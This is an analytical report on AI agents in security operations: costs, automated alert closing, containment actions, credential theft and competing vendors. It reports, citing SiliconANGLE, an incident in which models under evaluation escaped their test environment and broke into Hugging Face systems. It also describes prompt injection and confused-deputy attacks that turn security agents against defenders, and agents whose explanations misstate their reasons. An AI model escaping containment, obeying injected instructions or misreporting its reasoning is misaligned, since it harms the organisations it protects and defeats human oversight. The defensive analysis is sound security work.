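AI companies charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and writes (output). Elastic has published unusually detailed figures from its own SOC, which runs mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* puts a typical investigation of a Windows alert at about 113,000 tokens and $0.69, including a charge for Elastic's software.

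The table assumes 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens per investigation. It uses list prices as of late November and early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing* for the Claude models and OpenAI's *Flagship models* for the GPT models.

| Model | Cost per investigation | 10,000 alerts a day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.20 | $12,000 | $360,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | $6,000 | $180,000 |
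| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.30 | $3,000 | $90,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.15 | $1,500 | $45,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.015 | $150 | $4,500 |

The actual cost could be lower, because an agent sends the model much of the same text at every step. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price when Sonnet 5.5 rereads stored text. If 80,000 of the 100,000 input tokens were repeats, the investigation would cost about $0.16 instead of $0.30. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, but that discount doesn't suit investigations that should finish within minutes.

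The strongest model may also be awkward to use for security work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards send many cybersecurity questions to less capable models, although security teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

The design of the agent matters about as much as the choice of model. Elastic gave the same kind of Windows alert to a single general agent with 14 sets of instructions it could load as needed. This agent used about 649,000 tokens and cost $3.42 per alert, roughly five times as much as a group of specialised agents with fixed methods. In a small test on four Mac alerts, the general agent called the model an average of 12 times per alert, compared with four for the specialist. It used more than half of its calls to decide what to do next, and in two of the four cases it failed to trace where the suspicious program had come from, so the extra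 spending didn't produce a deeper investigation. Elastic later reduced the calls in one workload from as many as 19 to between seven and nine.

Analysts' time can cost more than the tokens. The 109 alerts passed on each day would take analysts 82 hours at 45 minutes each, the median in Prophet's survey. At $60 an hour, that is about $4,900 a day, compared with $3,000 for running Sonnet 5.5 on all 10,000 alerts. If Opus 5.5 cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, it would save about $4,000 a day in analysts' time but cost $3,000 a day more to run. If the agent's evidence let analysts review each alert in 15 minutes, however, the saving would be only about $1,350, less than the extra cost of the model.

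### Fixed rules before agents

Elastic uses ordinary software to close some alerts without sending them to a model. Its engineers tag each detection rule with the checks that apply to it, and the software runs those checks first. For an alert that involves an internet address, the software runs up to 16 database queries to find out whether the address belongs to the company's known systems. If any query finds a match, the software closes the alert and records the reason. These checks use no tokens and give the same answer every time.

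A flaw in a fixed check also recurs every time the check runs. Elastic has published a query that closes an alert if Okta recorded a low-risk sign-in from the same internet address in the past 24 hours. As written, the query doesn't require that the sign-in belong to the employee in the alert, so an intruder who shares an office network or a VPN address with an innocent employee could pass the check. Engineers can use the tags to keep such a check from running on alerts about stolen accounts, but only if they anticipate the problem.

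For the remaining alerts, the software collects records from more than 20 sources and gives them to a first agent, which uses about 50,000 tokens. If this agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the software closes it, typically within a minute. Otherwise, the software opens a case and calls specialised agents for the systems involved, such as Windows or AWS. These agents have instructions to record what happened without judging whether it was malicious, so that one agent's opinion doesn't influence the others. A final agent gives a verdict based only on what is already in the case, and can have the case closed. Analysts receive the remaining cases. Elastic reports that an investigation that took 30 minutes manually now takes under three.

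Suppose the fixed checks close 7,000 of the 10,000 daily alerts in the example and the first agent closes 2,500, leaving 500 for a full investigation. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the first agent would cost about $410 a day and the full investigations $150. The total of $560 is less than a fifth of the $3,000 it would cost to investigate every alert in full.

But every stage that can close alerts might close one for a real attack by mistake. If the fixed checks keep 98% of real attacks, and the first and final agents each keep 97% of those that reach them, the analysts receive only 92%. A buyer should therefore ask for the sensitivity of the whole chain, including the checks that don't use AI.

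### Finding the attacks an agent closed

An agent is easiest to check before it can close alerts. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* advises customers to let the AI label alerts first and compare its labels with the analysts' decisions. They can then turn on automatic closing for one detection rule at a time. Elastic also recommends monitoring missed attacks more closely than the length of the queue. Canale's results support this, since the model that closed 90% of false positives would have looked excellent if judged only by the number of alerts it closed.

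Once automatic closing is on, analysts can re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, ideally without seeing the agent's verdict. This will expose poor reasoning and common mistakes, but it is a weak test for missed attacks because they are so rare. In the example, the agent closes about 9,890 alerts a day, and on average only one real attack is among them every two days. Re-examining 20 closed alerts a day would occupy about two analysts, and after a month there would be a 97% chance that they had found no missed attacks. If the agent missed half of all attacks, that chance would still be 74%, so finding none would hardly distinguish the two cases.

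Analysts can find more mistakes, or more harmful ones, by choosing which alerts to sample. Good candidates are alerts that the agent closed after its searches found nothing, alerts about administrators' accounts, and types of alert that the agent has only recently begun to close. The sample can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole queue unless the team adjusts for the uneven sampling.

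Planting attacks is a far more efficient way to measure sensitivity. A tester carries out harmless versions of real attacks, confirms that each one raises an alert, and counts how many the agent passes on. Twenty tests would usually be enough to distinguish an agent that catches 95% of attacks from one that catches half. If an agent catches 95 out of 100, its true sensitivity for attacks of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%.

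That result may not carry over to other kinds of attack. Canale's complete system found 88% of attacks of the types its detection rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other attacks. It therefore helps if the tester hasn't seen the rules or the agent's instructions. The company also has to be careful about how it records the tests. Elastic's agents read how analysts closed similar cases over the past 30 days and treat the analysts' reasons as correct. If analysts file planted attacks under "harmless test", such an agent could learn to dismiss real attacks.

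The company can also check the agent against incidents that come to light in other ways, such as when a bank reports a fraudulent payment or an employee notices a strange message in the sent folder. Investigators can search for earlier alerts about the same accounts and machines and see what the agent did with them. These are real attacks rather than tests, but there may be only a few a year, and some intrusions are never discovered. For this check, the company needs the agent's records from the time, such as the searchable reason and the note that Elastic attaches to every alert its software closes.

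## What can go wrong when the software acts on its findings?

An agent that wrongly reports an attack wastes some of an analyst's time. If the software also acts on the mistake, it may lock an employee out or make a server unavailable to everyone who depends on it. Mave's customers set the rules for such actions, according to The Jerusalem Post, but Mave hasn't published its defaults. The approval gates that CybersecTools mentions cover only changes to detection rules, so a buyer would have to ask which actions Controller, Mave's response component, takes without human approval.

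### What the actions do, and what a mistake costs

The details vary between products, but the common actions work roughly like this:

| Action | Effect | Cost if the verdict is wrong | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | EDR software blocks all its network traffic except the link to the EDR service | A laptop's owner stops work, or a server's users all lose it | Quick, though interrupted jobs may need repair |
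| Disable an account | Nobody can sign in with it | The employee can't work, and any program that uses the account stops | Quick, if an administrator can still sign in |
| End an account's sessions | Everyone using the account has to sign in again | A minute or two of the employee's time | Unnecessary |
| Revoke an access key | Programs that use the key lose access | Those programs stop | An engineer has to issue and install a new key |
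| Quarantine an email or file | Users can no longer open it | A late invoice, or a broken application if it needed the file | Usually quick |

The harm from a mistaken action depends heavily on its target. Isolating the accountant's laptop in Leeds might lose her an hour of work. Isolating a hospital server that sends blood-test results to the wards would force staff back to phones and paper, and some patients would wait longer for treatment. The platform can treat the two machines differently only if somebody has recorded what the server does and keeps that record up to date.

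The agent may also disable an administrator's account by mistake. During an incident, administrators sign in at odd hours, connect to many machines and reset passwords, which can look a lot like an intrusion. Disabling such an account may lock out the person best placed to notice and reverse the mistake. Attackers also try to lock defenders out. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated breaches in 2025 in which intruders forced password changes on privileged accounts and cut off defenders' emergency access, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A sensible precaution is to keep an emergency account that the platform cannot disable and have people watch it closely.

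Containment can also do too little. In many systems, disabling an account blocks new sign-ins but leaves existing sessions running for a while, so the software has to end those separately.

### One mistake, repeated 3,000 times

In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 alerts a day, an agent with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly passed on about 100. If the software cut off a machine or an account each time, it would disrupt about 100 legitimate users or systems every day.

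Mistakes with a common cause could be much worse. Suppose the IT department installs an update overnight that runs an unfamiliar script on 3,000 laptops, and the EDR software raises an alert for each one. The alerts have nearly identical evidence, so an agent that misjudges one will probably misjudge most of them. Software could isolate all 3,000 laptops before anyone arrived at work, whereas an analyst isolating them by hand would stop after a few complaints.

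A limit of ten isolations an hour would prevent most of that damage. But ransomware spreading to 200 machines requires more than ten isolations, and an attacker might use up the allowance with decoys. The software should therefore call a person as soon as it reaches the limit, and that person needs a quick way to raise the limit.

Mate Security, one of Mave's competitors, says it scores every action on confidence, precision and reversibility before it runs. It enforces this outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't widen its own permissions. This separation is valuable because a model can fail to follow a rule in its instructions, whereas ordinary software that checks each request will block a forbidden one regardless of the model's reasoning.

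A confidence score is a weaker safeguard. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, one component was 95% confident that a mail program reconnecting to its server was an attack. Before relying on such scores, a company would have to use its own alerts to check that verdicts with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

Being able to reverse a containment step helps only if somebody notices the mistake. One answer is to make the step expire, for example after 30 minutes, unless an analyst renews it. This limits the harm to an innocent employee, but it also lets a real intruder back in if the analysts are too busy to renew it. Expiry is therefore better suited to cases with weak evidence about an ordinary laptop than to those with strong evidence that an administrator's account is compromised.

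### How long can an approval wait?

The best argument for letting software act alone is the speed of some attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) estimates that criminals take 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine. It calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest case it observed took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the attackers began taking data within four minutes of getting in. In its August update, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

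In Prophet's survey, an alert waited 55 minutes on average for an analyst. If requests for approval waited as long, many approvals would come too late. In the Leeds example, the intruder took 200 files in the roughly two minutes before the agent could reach a verdict. At that rate, the intruder would take another 5,500 files during a 55-minute wait. If the agent instead ended the session at once and its verdict was wrong, the accountant would only have to sign in again.

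Mate makes a similar argument about attacks by AI. According to SiliconANGLE, Mate cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mate took this as evidence that such attacks can move too fast for responses that wait in an approval queue. Mate and CrowdStrike both sell faster response, so they benefit if buyers accept this argument.

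Other figures suggest that the urgency doesn't apply to every attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security notes that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The 22 seconds also don't measure how soon a person starts working on the victim's network, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. In one case, the second group's first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection.

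Many intruders stay much longer. According to Kutscher, the median time before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, and for espionage cases it was 122 days. Waiting ten minutes for approval adds little to that. Acting too early may even help the intruder. If the agent in the Leeds case had disabled the accountant's account after its third query, it would have warned the intruder before anyone knew about the buyer's account.

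The fastest attacks aren't a strong argument for investigating agents either. An agent that needs three minutes for its six queries would have missed the 27-second case too. Only defences already in place could have stopped it, such as EDR software that immediately blocks a malicious program or network rules that keep laptops from connecting to one another.

Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?* takes a more cautious position than Mate and leaves final judgement and approval to human analysts. But approval can become a formality that delays the response and adds little protection. An analyst who handles 100 requests in a shift and spends 20 seconds on each has time to read the agent's summary but not to open the logs behind it.

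Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent is mildly reassuring, since analysts spent more time on malicious emails when they had the agent's help. But judging reported emails in a trial is different from approving the hundredth request to disable an account. A company can test whether its own analysts check requests before approving them by occasionally adding a simulated request that the evidence doesn't support and counting how many analysts refuse it.

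It can also ask for fewer approvals. *Security Autonomy Matrix* distinguishes authority (what an agent may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it). A cautious customer might let Controller end sessions on its own, disable ordinary accounts only with approval, and act against a server only with a senior colleague's approval. Mate's Gamebooks product lets customers write down such limits. The Next Web's *Mate Security unveils Gamebooks to bring trusted autonomy to AI-powered security investigations* describes rules that set which actions an agent may take and when it must stop, escalate or request approval.

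Dividing actions this way seems better than letting the software do everything on its own or requiring approval for every action. Ending a suspicious session does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and doing it immediately gives an analyst time to consider the more disruptive steps.

### When the evidence contains instructions

A security agent has to read text that attackers wrote. The fake invoice in the Leeds case is one example, but attackers can also choose file names, web addresses and the usernames they try at a login page, and these end up in logs. A language model receives this text alongside its real instructions and may follow a sentence in the evidence as if the security team had written it, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

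An attacker could use text to persuade the agent that an alert is harmless, or to turn its response against somebody else, such as the administrator investigating the intrusion. Darktrace's *7 MCP risks CISOs should consider and how to prepare*, about the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI agents to tools, describes a related problem called the confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions uses a legitimate-looking request to get an agent with broad permissions to change or delete important resources.

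CrowdStrike found that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Its announcement doesn't identify any of these tools as security agents. Kutscher describes malware that looks for AI command-line tools on an infected machine and runs its own prompts on them to search for configuration files. That attack requires access to the machine, whereas an attacker can send an email without breaking into anything first.

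Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures. Mandiant's testers nevertheless now include prompt injection in the attacks they simulate for clients. The concern about security agents therefore comes less from these reports of real attacks than from how the agents work, since they must read hostile text and may be able to act on it.

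Developers can train models to ignore instructions in evidence, and filters can remove suspicious text before a model reads it. Neither method always works, because attackers can keep rewording the text. An overly strict filter may also delete evidence. It is safer to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the model can do.

*Security Autonomy Matrix* quotes OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which recommends giving agents narrow permissions. For example, an agent that queries databases should have read-only access, and one that summarises email should not be able to send or delete messages. In a SOC, the agent that reads the invoice could return only the sender, the link and the recipients in a fixed format. A separate component that never sees the message text would then decide whether to end a session.

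The customer could also require evidence that the attacker can't easily write. For example, the sender of an email controls its text but not the identity provider's record of whether a device belongs to the company. Human approval helps too, though the same text may mislead an approver who reads only the agent's summary.

These measures mostly limit harmful actions. They do much less to stop an agent from wrongly closing an alert, because closing one doesn't require permission to change other systems and usually doesn't trigger an approval request. The random samples and planted attacks that companies use to look for missed attacks help more with this, especially if some planted attacks contain text aimed at the agent.

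### One product with keys to many tools

Mave's agents need credentials for every tool they search. Companies often grant such access through OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a password. Anyone who steals a token can usually do whatever the application could, and the second login check that protects employees' accounts doesn't apply.

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 illustrates the danger. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, made by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, from March to June an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

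From at least 8 to 18 August, the intruder used them to export large amounts of customers' Salesforce data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report for Google by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The intruder did not need to exploit a security flaw in Salesforce itself.

Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, put the number affected at hundreds, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". It is safer to say that hundreds of organisations were affected.

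Salesloft initially said that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised, after finding that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

According to Cloudflare's published timeline of its own case, the intruder first signed in on 12 August, spent several days counting records and checking the limits on requests, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem six days later. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text, so permission to read one system might have given the intruder access to others. It replaced all the tokens and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

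A similar theft in June 2026 affected security companies. Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that an intruder used an old credential to enter the systems of Klue, a business intelligence provider, and stole its customers' tokens. At least five security firms confirmed unauthorised access to their Salesforce accounts. Four of them, Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium, said their own products were unaffected.

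Neither Drift nor Klue was designed to disable accounts or isolate machines. A thief with Mave's read-only credentials might learn which alerts a customer was investigating. A thief with Controller's credentials might also be able to lock out the security team, possibly at several customers at once. This access makes Mave's credentials a more valuable target than a chatbot's, though it isn't evidence that Mave protects them badly.

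Attackers could also reach Mave or its competitors by breaking into a supplier of the software these companies build on. CrowdStrike reports that a group linked to North Korea planted malicious code in 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents.

Narrow permissions would limit the damage from a stolen token. Besides withholding the credentials for responding to incidents, a customer could exclude its most sensitive mailboxes. But if it excluded the executives' mailboxes, the agent couldn't find a fake invoice in them.

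Cloudflare recommends restricting the network addresses from which an integration can connect. That should stop a thief who uses a stolen token from an unapproved address, but not one who operates from inside the vendor's systems. Cloudflare also began changing its integration secrets every week. In the Cloudflare breach, less than five days passed between the intruder's first login and the theft, so a weekly change might not have come in time. Vendors can reduce the risk further by using tokens that last only minutes, although a thief who can request new ones would still get in.

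### What a log proves

For the Leeds case, part of the record that Mave promises might look like this, in an invented format:

```
09:14:02  query   identity provider   active sessions for jhartley   2 found
09:14:05  action  end session         jhartley, Singapore            success
09:14:06  query   identity provider   active sessions for jhartley   1 found
```

If ordinary software writes these entries as the events happen and nobody can change them later, they are good evidence that the platform ran both queries and ended the Singapore session. They don't prove that the remaining session belongs to the accountant or that the agent ran every query it should have. An analyst can investigate both, because the log records what the agent searched and what it received.

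The model's explanation is weaker evidence. For example, it might write that it ended the session because the accountant was using her laptop in Leeds. The laptop record may be real and the reason sensible, but the model could have reached its verdict from the country alone and added the laptop when it wrote the explanation. The explanation might also omit hostile text in an email that influenced the verdict. An analyst can test the stated reason by running the case several times with the laptop record and several times without it. If the verdicts stay the same, the laptop probably mattered less than the explanation suggests.

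Vega's *No Black Boxes* argues that analysts need the full chain of decisions and the raw data behind a verdict, because otherwise they waste time reconstructing the evidence. Vega sells this kind of transparency, but the point about raw data is sound, because analysts can't check a fluent explanation without it.

The customer also needs logs that the vendor doesn't control. In the Drift case, the intruder deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account 24 seconds after it finished, and Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from other logs. Such logs are harder to interpret when the thief uses a genuine token, because the requests appear to come from the trusted application. Larsen and colleagues told victims to look for unfamiliar network addresses and software names. A thief using Mave's token might be harder to notice than one using a chatbot's, because Mave's agents normally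 search through accounts, mailboxes and audit logs. Comparing the tools' request logs with Mave's record could expose the thief, because any request missing from Mave's record would need an explanation.

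## How does Mave compare with its competitors?

Mave has come out of stealth into a crowded market. SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), a ranking by a security research firm, counts nearly 140 vendors that use or market AI for security operations, and more than 60 that specialise in it. SACR evaluated 18 of them in depth. Mave is not among the 18 and was probably ineligible, because SACR considered only products that were publicly identifiable by the end of 2025.

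Most of these vendors promise roughly the same things as Mave. They differ more in what they give their agents, such as knowledge of the customer, a specially trained model, access to scattered data or a platform that already holds the logs.

### Agents that learn how a company works

Mate Security is easy to confuse with Mave. Both are Israeli, date from 2025, and sell agents that investigate alerts across a customer's existing tools. Mate's founders came from Microsoft and the cloud security company Wiz, and one used to run product development for Microsoft's Security Copilot, according to CTech's *Wiz and Microsoft alumni launch Mate with $15.5M Seed*.

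Mate's distinctive feature is a continuously updated map of the customer's organisation, which it calls the Security Context Graph. Mate Security says the graph draws on chat messages, wikis, tickets and written procedures as well as security tools. When an analyst closes a ticket, the software reconstructs the reasoning and stores it as a "memory" that agents can use in later cases. It gradually gives old memories less weight. The Next Web's *Mate Security Crosses $50M in Funding* (2026) gives the example of a burst of suspicious logins, which an agent could dismiss if it had a record of a security test the company had scheduled for that hour.

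Tsegai and colleagues recommended giving agents this sort of background, but it can also mislead them. In the Leeds example, the map would record that the buyer travels often, the same fact that led the company's detection rule to ignore her Singapore login. If an analyst wrongly closes a real attack, the reasoning could be saved as a memory that leads agents to dismiss the next one.

Mate's main accuracy measure is the share of incidents in which the agent and a human analyst reach the same verdict. This measure wouldn't expose such a mistake.

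In July 2026 Mate raised a $35 million Series A led by Canaan Partners. Together with a $15.5 million seed round, this brings its total to $50.5 million, about 50% more than Mave has raised. The Next Web also reports Mate's claim that it has grown more than 500% since the third quarter of 2025, but doesn't specify what grew. Mate was still in stealth that quarter, and came out in November 2025, so the starting figure was probably small, as it may have been for Mave's 400% growth.

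Mate has one clear advantage over Mave in that it names customers, including the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, the market research company AlphaSense and the theme park operator Merlin Entertainments. On Mate Security's *Continuous investigation* page, Bridgewater's security chief says the product "continuously learns how our environment operates". Mate chose the quotation and it contains no figures, but a prospective buyer can at least ask Bridgewater about the product.

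### A model trained for defence

Corma trains its own AI models. Its chief executive, Alon Pluda, told Forlini (2026), in *Corma raises $60 million from Sequoia*, that general models excel at writing code and finding bugs, skills that attackers also use. Pluda thinks defence depends more on finding a rare clue in many logs and staying consistent over thousands of steps.

Corma supports this with a test in which general models broke into simulated company networks and planted malicious files, and the same models were then asked to find them. Deutscher (2026), in *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*, reports that the models planted a file in 85% of runs but found only 12% of the files. Constantin (2026), in *Corma raised $60M from Sequoia to build the defensive AI*, gives the attackers' success rate as 88%. That may be a mix-up, since 88% is also the share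 of files the defenders missed.

The 12% is far below the 97.1% of attacks that AWS's agent recognised in SIR-Bench, but the tasks were different. AWS's agent investigated alerts, while models in Corma's test had to hunt for something hidden among dozens of tools. The result suggests that hunting is hard for general models, which matters for Mave's Warden if it runs on one, but it doesn't show that Corma's model hunts any better. To support that claim, Corma cites a comparison it ran itself on a benchmark called DefenseBench V5, where it says its model beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a combination of reliability and speed.

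Having its own model could free Corma from other companies' safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate security work. But Corma will have to keep spending heavily to stay competitive, because a new general model could overtake its own at any time. A company that rents its models can switch to the new one. Corma does have money to spend, having raised $185 million, more than five times as much as Mave. Sequoia Capital led a $60 million round in August 2026, and NEA led a $125 million round in November at a valuation of $1 billion.

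Corma sells its agents as "virtual human resources", and each customer decides how many it needs. The company claims that organisations using its model have cut response times by 94%, and Constantin adds a claim of 15 times wider security coverage. Forlini reports that Corma deployed its first model only six weeks before the August announcement, so both figures are based on at most six weeks of use.

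### Other companies that query data in place

Vega's pitch is very close to Mave's. Vega's *The Agentic Operating System* (2026) describes an investigation that matches the Leeds one apart from the names. An analyst asks agents to investigate a stolen credential, determine the blast radius and recommend containment. The agents compare sign-in records with activity on laptops and in the cloud, then return a finding for the analyst to approve.

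According to SACR, Vega is strongest at an earlier stage, detecting attacks. An engineer can write one detection rule and run it against several vendors' EDR products if each product reports the required fields. Vega also identifies attack techniques that the customer's tools can't detect because a rule or log is missing. Its agents can revoke a session or block a network address, but they ask for confirmation before high-impact actions. CybersecTools says Mave also offers "federated detection", but doesn't explain whether customers can write rules that work across products.

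Anvilogic also says that it leaves data in place, and that its search covers SIEMs, data lakes and cloud storage. Customers have usually already copied their logs into those stores, whereas Mave queries the identity provider or the EDR software directly. Anvilogic's agents also follow "Blueprints", which record how a particular team likes to work. This should make them more predictable than agents that choose every step, but less able to follow an unexpected clue.

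Anvilogic describes three large customers without naming them. One, a Fortune 100 telecommunications company, connected new data feeds in about 15 minutes each and cleared a backlog of more than 100. This saved time on moving data, so although Anvilogic sells federated search, part of its business still comes from centralising data. Another customer, a Fortune 200 energy company, resolved "more than 100 new cloud alerts" without hiring anyone. Anvilogic doesn't say how long this took, so it is unclear how heavy the workload was.

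7AI (2026) combines Mave's approach with Mate's. In August it launched what it calls a Federated SIEM, and its agents share a "Context Graph" of what is normal for the customer. Exaforce sells agents called Exabots and can also run the whole service for customers, as BetaNews' *Exaforce brings AI to the security operations center* explains. That could suit a company too small to supervise agents itself.

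### Agents inside a platform the customer already has

Google has added an investigation agent to Google SecOps, its security platform. According to Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, the agent gathers evidence for an alert, decodes disguised scripts, compares signals from different tools and gives a verdict with an explanation. It can also use Wiz's map of the customer's cloud, which links a weakness to the permissions and sensitive data an intruder could reach through it. This should help the agent estimate how much of the customer's cloud an attack could affect.

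The results in this table are the companies' own claims:

| Company | Design | Where the data is | Funding | Claimed customers or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mave | Agents query existing tools | Source tools | $34 million | Unnamed Fortune 50 companies; can investigate 100% of alerts |
| Mate Security | Agents use a map of the organisation | Source tools, plus Mate's own graph | $50.5 million | Six named customers; response time down 93% at Merlin |
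| Corma | Own models for defence | Takes in data from existing tools | $185 million | Unnamed Fortune 100 and 500 companies; response time down 94% |
| Vega | Detection and agents across scattered data | Source tools and existing stores | not given | Hours of investigation cut to minutes |
| Anvilogic | Agents follow the team's procedures | SIEMs, data lakes and cloud storage | not given | Three unnamed large companies |
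| 7AI | Federated search plus a map of the organisation | "Wherever it lives" | not given | Can investigate entirely new kinds of alert |
| Exaforce | Agents, with an optional managed service | not given | not given | Reasoning at the level of a senior analyst |
| Google | Agent in an existing platform | Google SecOps, with links to other tools | Part of Google | Response 50% faster |

Torq, an automation company in SACR's ranking, also claims a 94% fall in response time. An average can fall by 93% or 94% without anyone responding faster to an attack. Suppose 99 harmless alerts take an hour each to close and one real attack takes five hours, for an average of about 62 minutes. If agents then close each harmless alert in one minute and the attack still takes five hours, the average drops to about four minutes, a fall of 94%. This could explain any of the three claims if the company counts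 harmless alerts in its average, so a buyer should ask for the figure for real incidents alone.

### Which advantages are Mave's own?

The Jerusalem Post's account of the launch contains five selling points, and rivals offer some version of each:

| Mave's selling point | Rivals with a similar claim |
|---|---|
| Leaves data in the existing tools | Vega, Anvilogic, 7AI, Tuskira |
| Can investigate every alert | Mate (99% of alerts, including purely informational ones) |
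| Collects current data during the investigation | 7AI, Radiant Security |
| Acts only within the customer's rules | 7AI, Mate, Vega |
| Records queries, decisions and actions | Mate, Vega |

Help Net Security's *Tuskira replaces centralized detection model with real-time, distributed approach* gives Tuskira's version of the first claim, that it detects attacks "where the data lives". For the fourth claim, Help Net Security's *7AI enables end-to-end autonomous security operations* describes agents that isolate machines under authorisation policies. The last two rows match less closely. For example, Vega emphasises reasoning that analysts can check, while Mave promises a log of every query.

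On the second point, Mate arguably has the better evidence, because it cites what a specific company has done. It says AlphaSense has moved all its SOC investigations to Mate's agents.

Unlike Mate and 7AI, Mave promises to work without creating an additional database. Vega doesn't require a new central store either. Some customers will like this approach, because a map of a company's staff, habits and past security decisions would be valuable to an intruder. But Mave's agents still need information about which logins are normal for a travelling buyer. They could look this up each time in the IT systems they connect to, or Mave may keep some memory that it hasn't described.

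Mave's agents might still do better work than its competitors' agents, such as by writing better queries or missing fewer attacks, and customers would pay for that even if the products had identical features. Forrester (2026), an analyst firm, compared seven large security platforms and found that the most important difference between their AI agents was how the vendors tested them, but Mave hasn't published any tests.

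Mave could still stand out if its software can check the source system after an action to confirm that the action took effect. SACR found that few products do this, while investigation and summarising have become common. CybersecTools' phrase "closed-loop response" suggests that Mave's Controller does. A buyer could test this in an afternoon by having Controller disable a test account, re-enabling the account by hand, and checking whether the software detects the change.

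### Bundled agents against independent ones

Large vendors can sell most easily to their existing customers. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* describes how the biggest cloud companies bundle security features into spending that customers have already committed to. The features then seem almost free, while independent vendors have to justify a separate price. Bundling also avoids the extra credentials and slower joins of a federated product.

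The argument for independence is that few companies buy everything from one vendor. Suppose the company in Leeds uses Okta for sign-ins, CrowdStrike on its laptops, Microsoft for email and AWS for files. No vendor's platform holds all the evidence by default. Even the company's SIEM may lack much of it, as Omdia's survey found.

Large vendors know this and are opening their agents to other companies' products, so independents are no longer the only ones promising to work across vendors. Google's agents can reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Palo Alto Networks' *The SOC Is Now Agentic* advertises support for the same protocol and 1,100 integrations. That count shows little about what each integration can do, because one that can only open a ticket counts as much as one that can search a mailbox.

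Independent products also depend on their rivals. Mave's agents can search CrowdStrike's or Microsoft's products only through those companies' APIs, and both companies sell competing agents. If either restricted what its API returned, slowed it down or charged more for it, Mave's product would become worse. An outright block is unlikely because customers would object, but a large vendor could give its own agent better access.

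Mate has ties to some of the platform companies it competes with. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part in Mate's Series A, and Mate joined a startup accelerator run by CrowdStrike, AWS and Nvidia. Selling alongside the platforms may be safer for a small company than trying to replace them.

### Who is winning?

Independent vendors do best on product quality in SACR's ranking. All six in its top group are independent: Torq, BlinkOps, 7AI, Prophet Security, Exaforce and Swimlane. SACR places Palo Alto Networks in a group with strong delivery but a less unified design, and CrowdStrike in the lowest of the four groups. It places Mate among products with a strong design but a shorter record in real use.

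SACR concludes that no vendor is best for every type of customer. Palo Alto Networks and Swimlane do well in heavily regulated companies built around a SIEM, because these buyers value established controls. Torq and 7AI lead where logs are split between a SIEM and a data lake, which is probably also the best setting for Mave. 7AI and Exaforce lead in cloud-based companies without a SIEM.

The ranking leaves out Google and Microsoft, two of the companies best placed to bundle an agent with their other products. SACR also relied partly on vendors' briefings and demonstrations. The ranking measures products rather than sales, so a large vendor with a mediocre agent could still win if customers already have it and find it good enough.

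The acquisitions of 2026 give the large platforms more reason for confidence. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) identifies bringing AI tools in-house as a theme that has defined much of the year. In June, Cisco announced that it would buy WideField Security and build it into Splunk. *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* (Kovar, 2026) quotes a Splunk executive as saying the technology will help match identity and activity records from different sources. Mave has to solve the same problem when one accountant appears under three names.

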